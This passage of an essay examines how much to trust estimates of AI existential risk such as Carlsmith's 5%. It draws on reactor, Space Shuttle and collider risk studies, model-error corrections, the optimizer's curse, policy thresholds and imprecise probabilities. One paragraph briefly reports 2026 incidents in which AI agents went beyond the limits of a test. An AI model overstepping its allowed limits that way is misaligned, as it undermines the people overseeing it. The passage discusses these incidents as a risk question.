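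More data make the case against the study's figure less clear. American power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without another core melting. The study's figure implies a 22% chance of at least one melted core in that time, so the American record is quite compatible with it. The world record fits less well. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, power reactors worldwide had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had suffered three very severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The study's figure implies about a 4% chance of three or more.

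Even this comparison depends on which accidents are counted and how. Chernobyl's design was very different from the two American designs that Rasmussen's team had analysed. Three cores melted at Fukushima, but one tsunami caused all three failures. Counting them separately would cut the 4% to about 0.1%, but would wrongly treat them as independent. Including accidents at small or experimental reactors would change the result again. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the record favours a rate of 1 in 5,000 over the study's 1 in 20,000 by about 7 to 1. This evidence is useful, but it took thousands of reactor-years to accumulate.

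The Space Shuttle's record provided much clearer evidence. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle had ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers tended to give the higher risks, and managers the lowest. The fleet flew 135 times and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. That record is about 260,000 times as probable if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 100,000. Challenger's loss on the 25th flight was enough to favour the engineers' estimate by nearly 800 to 1. By comparison, reaching 2070 without a catastrophe would favour an estimate of 1% over Carlsmith's 5% by only 1.04 to 1.

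Feynman could see that the managers' figure was absurd before the second loss, because it implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expect to lose only one. Readers can apply the same test to estimates of existential risk. For example, Thorstad's 0.1% for premise 3 implies that someone who made a thousand equally confident claims about unsolved technical problems should expect only one to be wrong. It is hard to believe that anyone forecasts this subject so well. But the test catches only extreme credences, so it is of little use against Carlsmith's 40%.

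The Lewis review also shows that outsiders can establish that a study's range is too narrow, and find its analysis useful, without knowing whether its central figure is right. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Carlsmith's premises might likewise direct attention to the right problems even if 5% is a poor estimate.

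Reactor engineers had ways to correct their estimates that we lack for existential risk. They could measure how often a valve stuck, and after each accident they could improve the remaining reactors and revise their figures. Nobody has a failure record for premise 5, and an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to make such improvements. We also shouldn't infer that estimates of existential risk are too low from the fact that some famous engineering estimates were. People remember those estimates because accidents followed, and they seldom go back to check high risk estimates for machines that never failed.

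The Shuttle's near misses are perhaps the closest parallel to the incidents of 2026. Several flights before the Challenger's last had returned with damaged seals in their booster rockets, and managers took each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable. Feynman thought the damage was a sign that something was wrong, since the designers had never meant the seals to erode. His reasoning also applies to agents that go beyond the limits of a test without doing much harm. But engineers knew that hot gas escaping through a failed seal could burn through whatever was beside it and destroy the shuttle. No one knows nearly as well how a break-in during a test could lead to the permanent loss of human control, so a near miss in AI is much harder to turn into a probability.

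## Allowing for a wrong model and for selective attention

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, a figure that depended on their understanding of how shuttles fail being correct. Any calculated risk depends on its underlying argument in the same way. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a report's estimate of one in a billion for a catastrophe is the probability assuming that the report's argument is sound. The paper proposes a correction for the possibility that the argument is flawed.

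### The correction

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A). Its reader has to judge how likely the argument is to be unsound and how high the risk would be if it were.

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that its argument is unsound, in which case the risk would be 0.1%. The possibility of an unsound argument contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the overall risk, and the report's estimate adds only about another billionth. The overall risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure.

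Now take an estimate of 5% and an 80% chance that the argument is sound:

- If the risk would otherwise be 1%, the total is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1%, or 4.2%.
- If it would otherwise be 20%, the total is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%.

This second total must lie between 4% and 24%, whatever the risk would be if the argument were unsound. The one-in-a-billion estimate could fall by at most a thousandth of its value, but it could rise a millionfold. The possibility of error therefore dominates very small estimates and nearly always raises them. It can move middling estimates either way and usually lowers very high ones. For example, if there were a 20% chance that Soares's 77% rested on an unsound argument, and the risk in that case were 10%, the total would be about 64%.

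Ord and colleagues thought the correction hardly matters for moderate estimates, and gave the example of 10% becoming 10.001%. Their example assumes a tiny chance of serious error, which few people would claim for six judgements about the world in 2070.

Of the estimates by Carlsmith's reviewers, Thorstad's changes most when we allow for a wrong model. He put the risk at 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is unsound, and the risk in that case is Carlsmith's 5%, the total risk is about 0.05%, or 2,500 times his estimate. Even a 1 in 250,000 chance that his reasoning is unsound would double his estimate.

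### How often arguments fail

Journals retract about 1 in 16,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum for the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible failures in a risk estimate into those of theory, model and calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory was at fault, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one kind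 of lithium.

Mistakes in calculation are common too, though nobody has reliable statistics on how often risk assessments contain them. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in roughly 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues suggest a 0.1% chance of a mistake in each simple calculation.

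These rates come from medicine and published science, so they are a poor guide to any particular argument about AI. A rounding error in a medical paper seldom changes its conclusion. An argument like Carlsmith's contains very little arithmetic to get wrong, but it also lacks the well-tested theory that makes errors in physics less likely.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people worried that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert the planet into a different kind of matter. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. This estimate was based on the argument that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and that dangerous strangelets would have made stars explode more often than astronomers observe.

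This argument had around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the analysis reported.

Five years after the collider began running, Tegmark and Bostrom reported that the earlier limit on its risk was flawed, because observers would find their own planet intact however common such disasters were. Their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk. If Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence, this may not have been a flaw.

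Physicists took a better approach with the Large Hadron Collider, where the main fear was of black holes. They gave three arguments, each of which would hold even if the earlier ones failed. First, several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep any electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

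If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1 million. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single mistake undermines all three, the chance that all three fail is at least 1 in 1,000.

The physicists' paper gave no probability, but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote it, cited chances below 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Any realistic chance of a mistake makes such a number irrelevant to the actual risk.

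Ord and colleagues instead asked what would make the risk acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the arguments had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given unsound arguments would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

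A physicist could reply that even if a safety argument is flawed, the collider would still have to produce a black hole, and the black hole would have to grow, before there was any danger. This seems right, and it might justify a figure far below 0.15%, but it is a further argument that somebody would have to write down and check.

### Who can say how likely the model is to be wrong?

We can't use a model to calculate the probability that the same model is wrong. We might estimate that probability with a second model, but the second model could be wrong too. Ord and colleagues accept this, and admit that we have very little idea how likely disaster would be if the arguments for the collider's safety failed.

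They reply that a reader who leaves the term out has still chosen a value for it. Taking a report's figure at face value means assuming either that the argument cannot be unsound or that the risk would be the same if it were. Neither assumption is believable when the figure is one in a billion. The second is more reasonable at 5%, because someone who suspects a flaw in Carlsmith's argument but has no idea whether it makes the estimate too high or too low could sensibly stay at 5%.

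*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies similarly to people who say that probabilities of AI disaster have no basis. The engineers who worried about the Challenger had no large statistical trials either. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough judgements. This is a good reason to use a rough number, but it doesn't make the number more accurate.

Ord and colleagues also apply the correction to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in 10 million, because there is a 10% chance that the right estimate is one in a million. They don't think this reasoning would stop people from dropping a pencil, because there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, and dropping it seems no more likely to do so than holding on to it.

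For Carlsmith's estimate, "unsound" would have to mean that the premises divide up the question in the wrong way, for example because future AI systems don't separate neatly into those that seek power and those that don't. It can't just mean that a premise is false, because his credences already allow for that.

Readers can also easily count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith says he tried to "hazily incorporate" some general doubts about his argument into his credences. Suppose his estimate without those doubts would have been 6%, and he then allowed a 20% chance that the argument was unsound, with a 1% risk in that case. His adjusted estimate would be 5%. A reader who lowers that 5% to 4.2% for the same reason is repeating an adjustment Carlsmith already made.

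### Why the top of a list tends to be too high

Even when each estimate is right on average, the highest one on a list tends to be too high. Suppose two threats each have a true risk of 1%, and an estimator is equally likely to put each at 0.5% or 1.5%. The higher of her two estimates will be 1.5% three times out of four, so it averages 1.25%. With five such threats, the highest averages 1.47%.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which is about managers who choose the project with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed. In their example, three projects are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With 30 projects, it is about 2, according to a textbook quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

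The effect is weaker when the options really differ, because errors are then less likely to change their order. Smith and Winkler found that the average disappointment fell from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values were one standard deviation apart. They had first reported 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation, which they corrected in 2007. The mistake is another example of the calculation errors that Ord and colleagues discuss.

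Selection misleads most when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Suppose scientists have measured one threat well and correctly put it at 1%. Five other threats each have a true risk of 0.5%, but there is so little evidence about them that the estimator in effect rolls a die for each, saying 2% if it lands on six and 0.2% otherwise. Those estimates are also right on average. But there is a 60% chance that at least one of the five comes out at 2% and goes to the top of the list, above the well-measured threat, which is twice as dangerous.

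Companies meet the same problem when they test many changes to a website and keep those that performed best. Mudd and colleagues (2025) report that the exaggeration grows with the noise in the measurements and with the threshold for choosing a result. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that the problem affects charity too, because donors know much less about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving poor people cash.

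### The claim that top estimates are 50,000 times too high

A simulation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum applies this reasoning to existential risks. It works as follows:

1. It draws true probabilities for 100 threats. None is below 1 in 10 million, and threats above any given level become ten times rarer each time the level rises tenfold.
2. It multiplies each probability by a random error to get an estimate. About two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth, and overestimates are as likely as underestimates. Anything above 100% becomes 100%.
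3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the truth. It repeats all this thousands of times.

The top threat typically appeared to have about a 1 in 100 chance of wiping out humanity, when the true chance was about 1 in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000 with 100 threats and about 1,000 with ten.

In another version, half the threats had much better evidence than the other, more speculative half. The worst speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the worst of the better-understood ones, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, and the author suggests that error alone could produce a gap that large.

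Whether the simulation applies to real estimates depends on its assumptions. The first step implies only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true risk of 1% or more. Anyone who believes that should distrust every estimate of 1%, even one for a threat chosen at random. The author chose the minimum of 1 in 10 million to make the top estimates resemble published ones. This choice was partly justified, because with errors this large, a minimum a hundred times higher would have pushed the typical top estimate to around 100%.

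The result depends heavily on whether the errors are really that large. The author based their size on how widely experts disagree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, however, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. If their estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of them are within a factor of 18 of the median, rather than the model's factor of 100. Using 18 in the same model reduces the typical overestimate to a factor of roughly 700, or about 80 with ten threats, which is still enormous. But disagreement is only a rough measure of error, because it doesn't reflect mistakes that everyone shares and it includes differences over what the question means.

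A commenter thought that the simulation's parameters fully explained its result. In response, the author reran it with smaller errors and a much wider range of true risks, and the typical overestimate was still more than a hundredfold.

The simulation also treats the errors for different threats as independent, but in the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. An error that raises every estimate by the same factor doesn't change their order, so it doesn't contribute to the curse, although it leaves all the estimates too high.

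Another objection is that Carlsmith estimated the risk from one threat rather than ranking a hundred, and a fresh estimate of a threat that somebody else ranked first isn't exaggerated by that selection. In the example with two threats, a second estimator with independent errors would put the top-ranked threat at 1% on average. But Carlsmith's errors may not be independent. People were discussing AI because others had already called it a serious danger, and he learned about it largely from those others. The simulation paper gives a similar explanation for why different groups keep ranking the same few threats highest.

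The direction of the effect is therefore believable, at least for poorly understood threats that attracted attention because of a high early estimate, but the factor of 50,000 is not. The author himself says that the model has too little data and rigour to support a precise number.

### Moving an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have believed before making the estimate. In the simplest case:

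revised estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

Both spreads are standard deviations. If they are equal, the estimate and the prior each get half the weight. If the errors are twice as spread out as the true values, the estimate gets a fifth of the weight. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The correction for a wrong model is also a weighted average. The estimate's weight is the chance that the argument is sound, and the risk if the argument is unsound takes the place of the prior.

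If every option has the same prior and equally reliable evidence, shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged and only lowers the estimate for the top-ranked option. It can change the ranking when the evidence for some options is weaker. The charity evaluator GiveWell does something similar when it multiplies the estimated benefit of treating children for worms by 0.13, because that estimate relies heavily on one experiment.

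The prior is hard to choose. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that the correction removes the bias only if the prior matches the real distribution of values. A company that has tested thousands of website changes can estimate that distribution from its own results. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls publishing an article much like Smith and Winkler's a year after theirs, and says that both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a standard method for learning about individual cases and their group at the same time. For existential risks, there are no results from which to estimate the prior.

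The prior can matter more than everything else. Suppose each serious threat has a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and every other threat has a 1 in 10,000 chance. An estimator gives a figure of 10% for 80% of the serious threats, but also mistakenly gives it for 5% of the others. The table shows what a reader should conclude when the estimator says 10%.

| Share of threats that are serious | Chance that this one is serious | Risk after the correction |
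|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 6.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.17% |

The estimator is equally reliable in every row, but the answers differ by a factor of almost 40. Two readers could agree about everything she wrote and still reach different answers because they disagree about the first column.

A rough allowance for error is usually better than none, but an adjustment based on a guessed prior is as hard to test as the estimate it adjusts. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* raised this problem. One wasn't sure which prior to use for this kind of question, and suggested trusting an argument less the more steps it has. Another went too far in complaining that the adjusted figures are just a new set of estimates with the same problem.

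Carlsmith's scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He doesn't think this rules out all forecasts, such as those of a bigger economy or a hotter climate.

Someone who classes the argument with detailed predictions about distant technology will start from a very low prior, while someone who classes it with cases in which a more capable group displaced a less capable one will start much higher. This is the reference-class problem again, and the shrinkage formula can't solve it.

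Specificity alone should not lower Carlsmith's estimate much further, because multiplying the credences for the six steps already accounts for how unlikely it is that all of them happen. His other worry, that the future will depart from the story in ways nobody has considered, is harder to answer. It gives some reason to think the chain of steps is mistaken, but an unforeseen development could also lead to catastrophe by a route he left out.

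## Deciding how much weight to give the number

People have to decide whether to fund safety research, restrict a technology or do nothing, even if they never agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Some would use a figure like Carlsmith's 5% as it stands, while others would keep it out of public policy, replace it with a range, or attach a separate statement of confidence. Often the decision doesn't depend on the exact figure, and there is a simple way to check whether it does.

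### Does the decision depend on the number?

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and has probability p if nobody takes a certain measure. The measure costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk. Its expected benefit is p × r × L, so it pays when

p > c/(rL)

A measure that removes 1% of the risk would lower a 5% probability of catastrophe to 4.95%. If the measure costs 0.005% of L, the threshold is 0.005% divided by 1%, or 0.5%. Carlsmith's range runs from about 1% to 40%, so the measure is worth taking at any probability in that range. Someone at 1% and someone at 40% can both support it without settling their disagreement. If it costs 0.02% of L, the threshold rises to 2%, and only the person at 40% would support it.

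The cost should be calculated net of any other benefits. A programme that protects hospitals and power stations from ordinary hackers might be worth its price even if AI never threatens anyone's survival. Its net cost would then be zero or less, so it would be worth funding however small p is.

r is as hard to test as p, because nobody will ever observe a risk falling from 5% to 4.95%. If the cheaper measure removes only 0.1% of the risk, its threshold rises from 0.5% to 5%, well inside the disputed range. If the measure would make a catastrophe more likely, r is negative and no value of p can justify it.

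The two quantities may also be linked. Suppose safe AI is equally likely to be easy to build, with a risk of 1%, or hard, with a risk of 9%. A research programme would remove 2% of the risk in the easy case and nothing in the hard one. Multiplying the average risk of 5% by the average reduction of 1% gives a benefit of 0.05% of L. But the programme helps only in the easy case, where there is little risk to remove, so the real expected benefit is half of 2% of 1%, or 0.01% of L. If the programme cost 0.02% of L, multiplying the averages would wrongly suggest that it was worth funding.

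The test compares a measure only with doing nothing, so a measure that passes could still be a worse use of the money than something else.

### Using the credence as it stands

Scott Alexander defends the use of plain numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, partly because words are ambiguous. If a team of experts calls a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely", they might mean it is as unlikely as reaching Pluto by then, which could just about happen if everything went right, or as unlikely as reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would require new physics. Giving a figure such as 5% makes their meaning clear. Alexander answers the objection that such figures are falsely precise by citing research that found superforecasters' extra digits informative. When they say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%.

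Critics also complain that a bare number hides how little its author knows. Alexander responds with an example of three coins. One is fair, one is biased in a direction you don't know, and the third may actually be some unknown process whose outcomes he has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you how. He argues that you should give heads 50% in all three cases, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of knowledge behind it. Yes-or-no answers also leave out the amount of evidence, which people can ask about separately. Alexander would answer "no" if you asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, though he has dozens of good studies for the first answer and none for the second.

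A defender of plain numbers can add that every choice implies a credence. A government that considers and rejects the measure costing 0.02% of L is acting as if the risk were below 2%, whether or not any official would say so.

This is right about the action but not necessarily about the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent. If you improve one option slightly, an indifferent person will choose it, but an undecided person may stay undecided. An official who can't decide about a measure costing 0.02% of L will probably still be undecided at 0.019%, so her eventual choice doesn't reveal an exact credence. But she still has to choose, and a number would let other people see the assumption behind her choice.

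Alexander also claims that someone with no knowledge of whether AI can destroy the world should say 50%. This seems wrong, because the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. A person who knows nothing about whether humanity will flourish, decline or die out could just as well give each a third. But his argument doesn't depend on this claim, because nobody is that ignorant. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new kind of nutcracker.

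Alexander's best evidence that these numbers are useful comes from questions whose answers we eventually learn. If the forecasting team Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader who relies on such estimates will do better over time than one who picks figures at random. We have no such evidence for AI catastrophe, and Alexander accepts that people should hold those probabilities more lightly. For AI, he shows that a number conveys an opinion clearly, but not that the opinion is accurate.

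### Keeping the numbers out of public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They don't mind academics producing estimates of AI risk or companies using them, but they object to governments using such estimates to justify coercion.

They argue that a government must be able to explain its reasons to the people it restricts, and that it shouldn't limit anyone's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from such models. If they ask why they must accept it, "an expert's judgement is 5%" gives them nothing to inspect. Carlsmith's report gives them much more, but his estimate is opaque, so they couldn't check whether the risk is high enough to justify the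 ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people communicate much by giving these numbers. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone about a thousand times less worried. They think experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. The example also supports Alexander, because if Khan had just said she was optimistic, nobody would have discovered how differently she used the word.

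Instead of restrictions, they want policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Under the test, these measures have a threshold of zero. Their later paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), lists many examples, including research on AI risks, early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 40% could agree on most of these.

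A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. The essay asserts that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anybody could know that. The reader also thought that if policies must help when the risk is negligible, they should also have to help when it is high.

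Narayanan and Kapoor argue for their claim in *AI as Normal Technology*. They say limits on who may build powerful AI would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread. If only a few companies had such models, many services would depend on the same one and share its weaknesses, and fewer outside researchers could study it for dangers. These arguments are serious, but they are about r and rely on judgements about an unprecedented future. If such judgements are too unreliable to justify a restriction, they are also too unreliable to show that a restriction would backfire.

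The same paper recommends some measures that are sensible only under certain estimates of the risk. Promoting competition, partly through open models, would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but the paper notes that it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It advises policymakers to pursue such measures cautiously for now and to be ready to change course. That may well be good advice, but it makes sense only for someone who thinks loss of control is fairly unlikely. The policy therefore still depends on a probability, which citizens can't inspect because nobody has stated it.

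### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not examine why estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of evidence on people who want restrictions. They would do so if anyone used low estimates to argue for restrictions.

This burden is a rule about when to act, not evidence that AI is safe. A criminal court acquits a defendant who is probably guilty if there is still reasonable doubt, and the acquittal doesn't make him likely to be innocent.

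It also matters how heavy the burden is. One way to set it is to require a restriction's expected benefit to be at least k times its cost, which makes the threshold kc/(rL). For the measure costing 0.005% of L, a k of 10 raises the threshold from 0.5% to 5%. This is a reasonable way to protect people's freedom, but the decision still depends on p. Only an infinite k would make p irrelevant, and a government that adopted one could never restrict anybody on the basis of a judged probability, even to impose a quarantine in the first weeks of an unfamiliar disease.

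The asymmetry is also less clear once we ask who bears the risk. People who want to use open models can reasonably reject the claim that AI might destroy humanity, but everyone else would be exposed to the danger and can reasonably reject the claim that it is negligible. The law doesn't always put the burden on the side that wants a restriction. A company has to show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it, while the makers of most other products do not. A heavy burden on regulators makes the most sense when they can correct a mistake later, which they couldn't do after an existential catastrophe.

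The demand for reasons that people can inspect is a stronger argument than the asymmetry. A government that relies on an estimate of 5% can at least publish where the estimate came from, how much it could change, and what the policy would be if it were 1%.

### Replacing the number with a range

Some philosophers think that a single number is the wrong response to poor evidence, however it is used. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates this view with an example before arguing against it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54% or 18%, seems arbitrary. Defenders of imprecise probabilities would give a range, such as 10% to 80%.

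A range can express a difference that is hidden in Alexander's coin example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender of ranges would give exactly 50% for a coin known to be fair, and a range of 0 to 100% for a coin of unknown bias. A range can also come from precise figures. If two steps each have a 60% chance and nobody knows how they are linked, the chance of both is between 20% and 60%. Multiplying the two chances to get 36% assumes that the steps are independent.

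Anyone willing to weight the parts of Carlsmith's 1% to 40% range by plausibility can average it into a single credence. The range is therefore not quite an imprecise probability, which is for people who think the evidence doesn't justify any such weights.

Elga's objection is that ranges permit foolish choices. He imagines somebody who is about to be offered two bets on rain, one straight after the other:

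- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. Someone with a single credence should take bet A if it is below 60% and bet B if it is above 40%, so she should always take at least one. But for someone whose range is 10% to 80%, each bet is worth taking at some credences in the range but not at others. If that makes each bet optional, she may refuse both and give up a certain $5.

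A government could make the same mistake. Suppose its range for the probability of a catastrophe is 1% to 40%. Scrapping a clumsy safety rule would save 0.03% of L and raise the risk by a hundredth of its current value, so it is worthwhile if the risk is below 3%. A better-designed programme would cost 0.02% of L and lower the risk by the same amount, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. Doing both would save 0.01% of L and leave the risk unchanged, however high it is. But a government that considers each proposal separately can treat both as optional and reject them.

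Elga considers three rules that would prevent this and rejects each one. The person could bet as if her credence were 45%, the midpoint of her range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to her, which is the kind of precision she wanted to avoid. Her range could shrink to 60–80% when she refuses bet A, so that she has to accept bet B. But that would be like becoming confident of rain because you had put on a raincoat. Or she could plan to accept bet B when she refuses bet A, and stick to that plan. Elga replies that if she cares only about money, bet B offers her the same gains and losses whether or not she has refused bet A, so her earlier refusal shouldn't matter. He concludes that a perfectly rational person would always have a single credence.

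Other philosophers disagree. In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) argues that an acceptable rule does handle these two bets, but then constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder for defenders of ranges to answer. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires.

Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that his argument does not defeat the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case expected result. Someone who knows that she will follow this rule can foresee that if she accepts bet A she will also accept bet B, and that the two together guarantee her $5, while refusing bet A will leave her with nothing. She therefore accepts both. Oddly, following the rule sometimes means paying to avoid learning something relevant.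 The top of the range would also decide every question about safety measures. With a range of 1% to 40%, a government following the rule would adopt the same measures as one that was sure of 40%, even though the 40% is no better supported than the 5%.

In a 2026 discussion under *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Elga's paper, one commenter said that a person who knows both of Elga's bets are coming should compare four plans: A, B, both or neither. Since "both" always beats "neither" by $5, she can rule out "neither". This resembles the planning rule that Elga rejects, and he would reply that she still has no reason to follow the plan once she has refused bet A. Even so, the commenter's advice seems sound for governments, because they can consider proposals together in a budget and, unlike Elga's gambler, usually have reasons to keep to a plan.

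Elga's conclusion also applies only to perfectly rational people, and an official who gives a range because she can't choose between 2% and 10% doesn't claim to be one. She can use her range to check whether her decision depends on the disputed number. If the threshold is outside the range, every probability in the range supports the same decision. If it is inside, she needs either to weight the different parts of the range, which gives her a single credence again, or to use another rule, such as the worst-case one.

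### Reporting confidence separately

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how officials use uncertain judgements, divide confidence into three parts: how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's opinions vary, and how much new information would change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on weak evidence and that opinions about them vary too widely. Carlsmith's estimate has the second problem, since his reviewers disagreed widely.

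A probability range can be wide because evidence is missing or because it conflicts, and the two causes are worth separating because they call for different responses. Suppose one witness tells you that a coin favours heads, and another, equally reliable, tells you that it favours tails. You might give this coin as wide a range as one you know nothing about, even though you have more evidence about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that the width of a range doesn't measure how much evidence there is. For the unknown coin you need evidence of any kind, but for the disputed coin you need to find out which witness is wrong.

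Readers may mistake low confidence in an estimate for a low probability of catastrophe. Someone who cuts an estimate from 5% to 2% because it is "only a guess" has made a new estimate, and should explain why the original was more likely to be too high than too low.

### Why two estimates of 5% can deserve different treatment

Alexander says that anyone who wants to know how much evidence a number is based on can ask. It is useful to ask how resilient the credence is, meaning how little you would expect it to move with more evidence or reflection. If you have seen a coin land heads 50 times in 100 tosses, one more head should raise your credence in heads on the next toss from 50% to only about 50.5%. If you have never seen the coin tossed and consider every possible bias equally plausible, one head should raise it from 50% to 67%.

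Suppose two dangers each have an estimated risk of 5%. For the first, scientists have a long record and expect to learn nothing more. For the second, there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 21%, which averages 5%. A one-year study would show which figure is correct. In both cases, a measure costing 3% of L would remove the risk completely.

Acting at once has an expected gain of 5% minus 3%, or 2% of L, for either danger. For the second danger, waiting for the study is better. There is a 20% chance that it will reveal a risk of 21%, in which case the measure gains 18% of L. Otherwise nobody pays for the measure. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 20% of 18%, or 3.6% of L. This is 1.6% of L more than acting at once, so a study is worth up to that much for the second danger and nothing for the first.

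Waiting can also be a mistake. If the measure could remove only half the risk after a year's delay, the expected gain from waiting would fall to 1.5% of L, and it would be better to act at once. If no study could distinguish the two possibilities in time, the second danger's low resilience would make no difference to the decision.

So resilience affects whether to investigate, wait or prefer reversible measures, but not a single choice that has to be made now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that low resilience can't justify preferring a bet on the fair coin to an identical bet on the unknown one, unless we abandon the standard rule of maximising expected value.

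Carlsmith's 5% estimate is not very resilient, since it more than doubled within about a year. But some of its movement is due to his mood, which isn't evidence about AI. Resilience is also hard to judge in advance, because someone who has missed an important consideration can't say how much it would change her estimate, and may think the estimate is more settled than it is.

### Enormous losses and tiny probabilities

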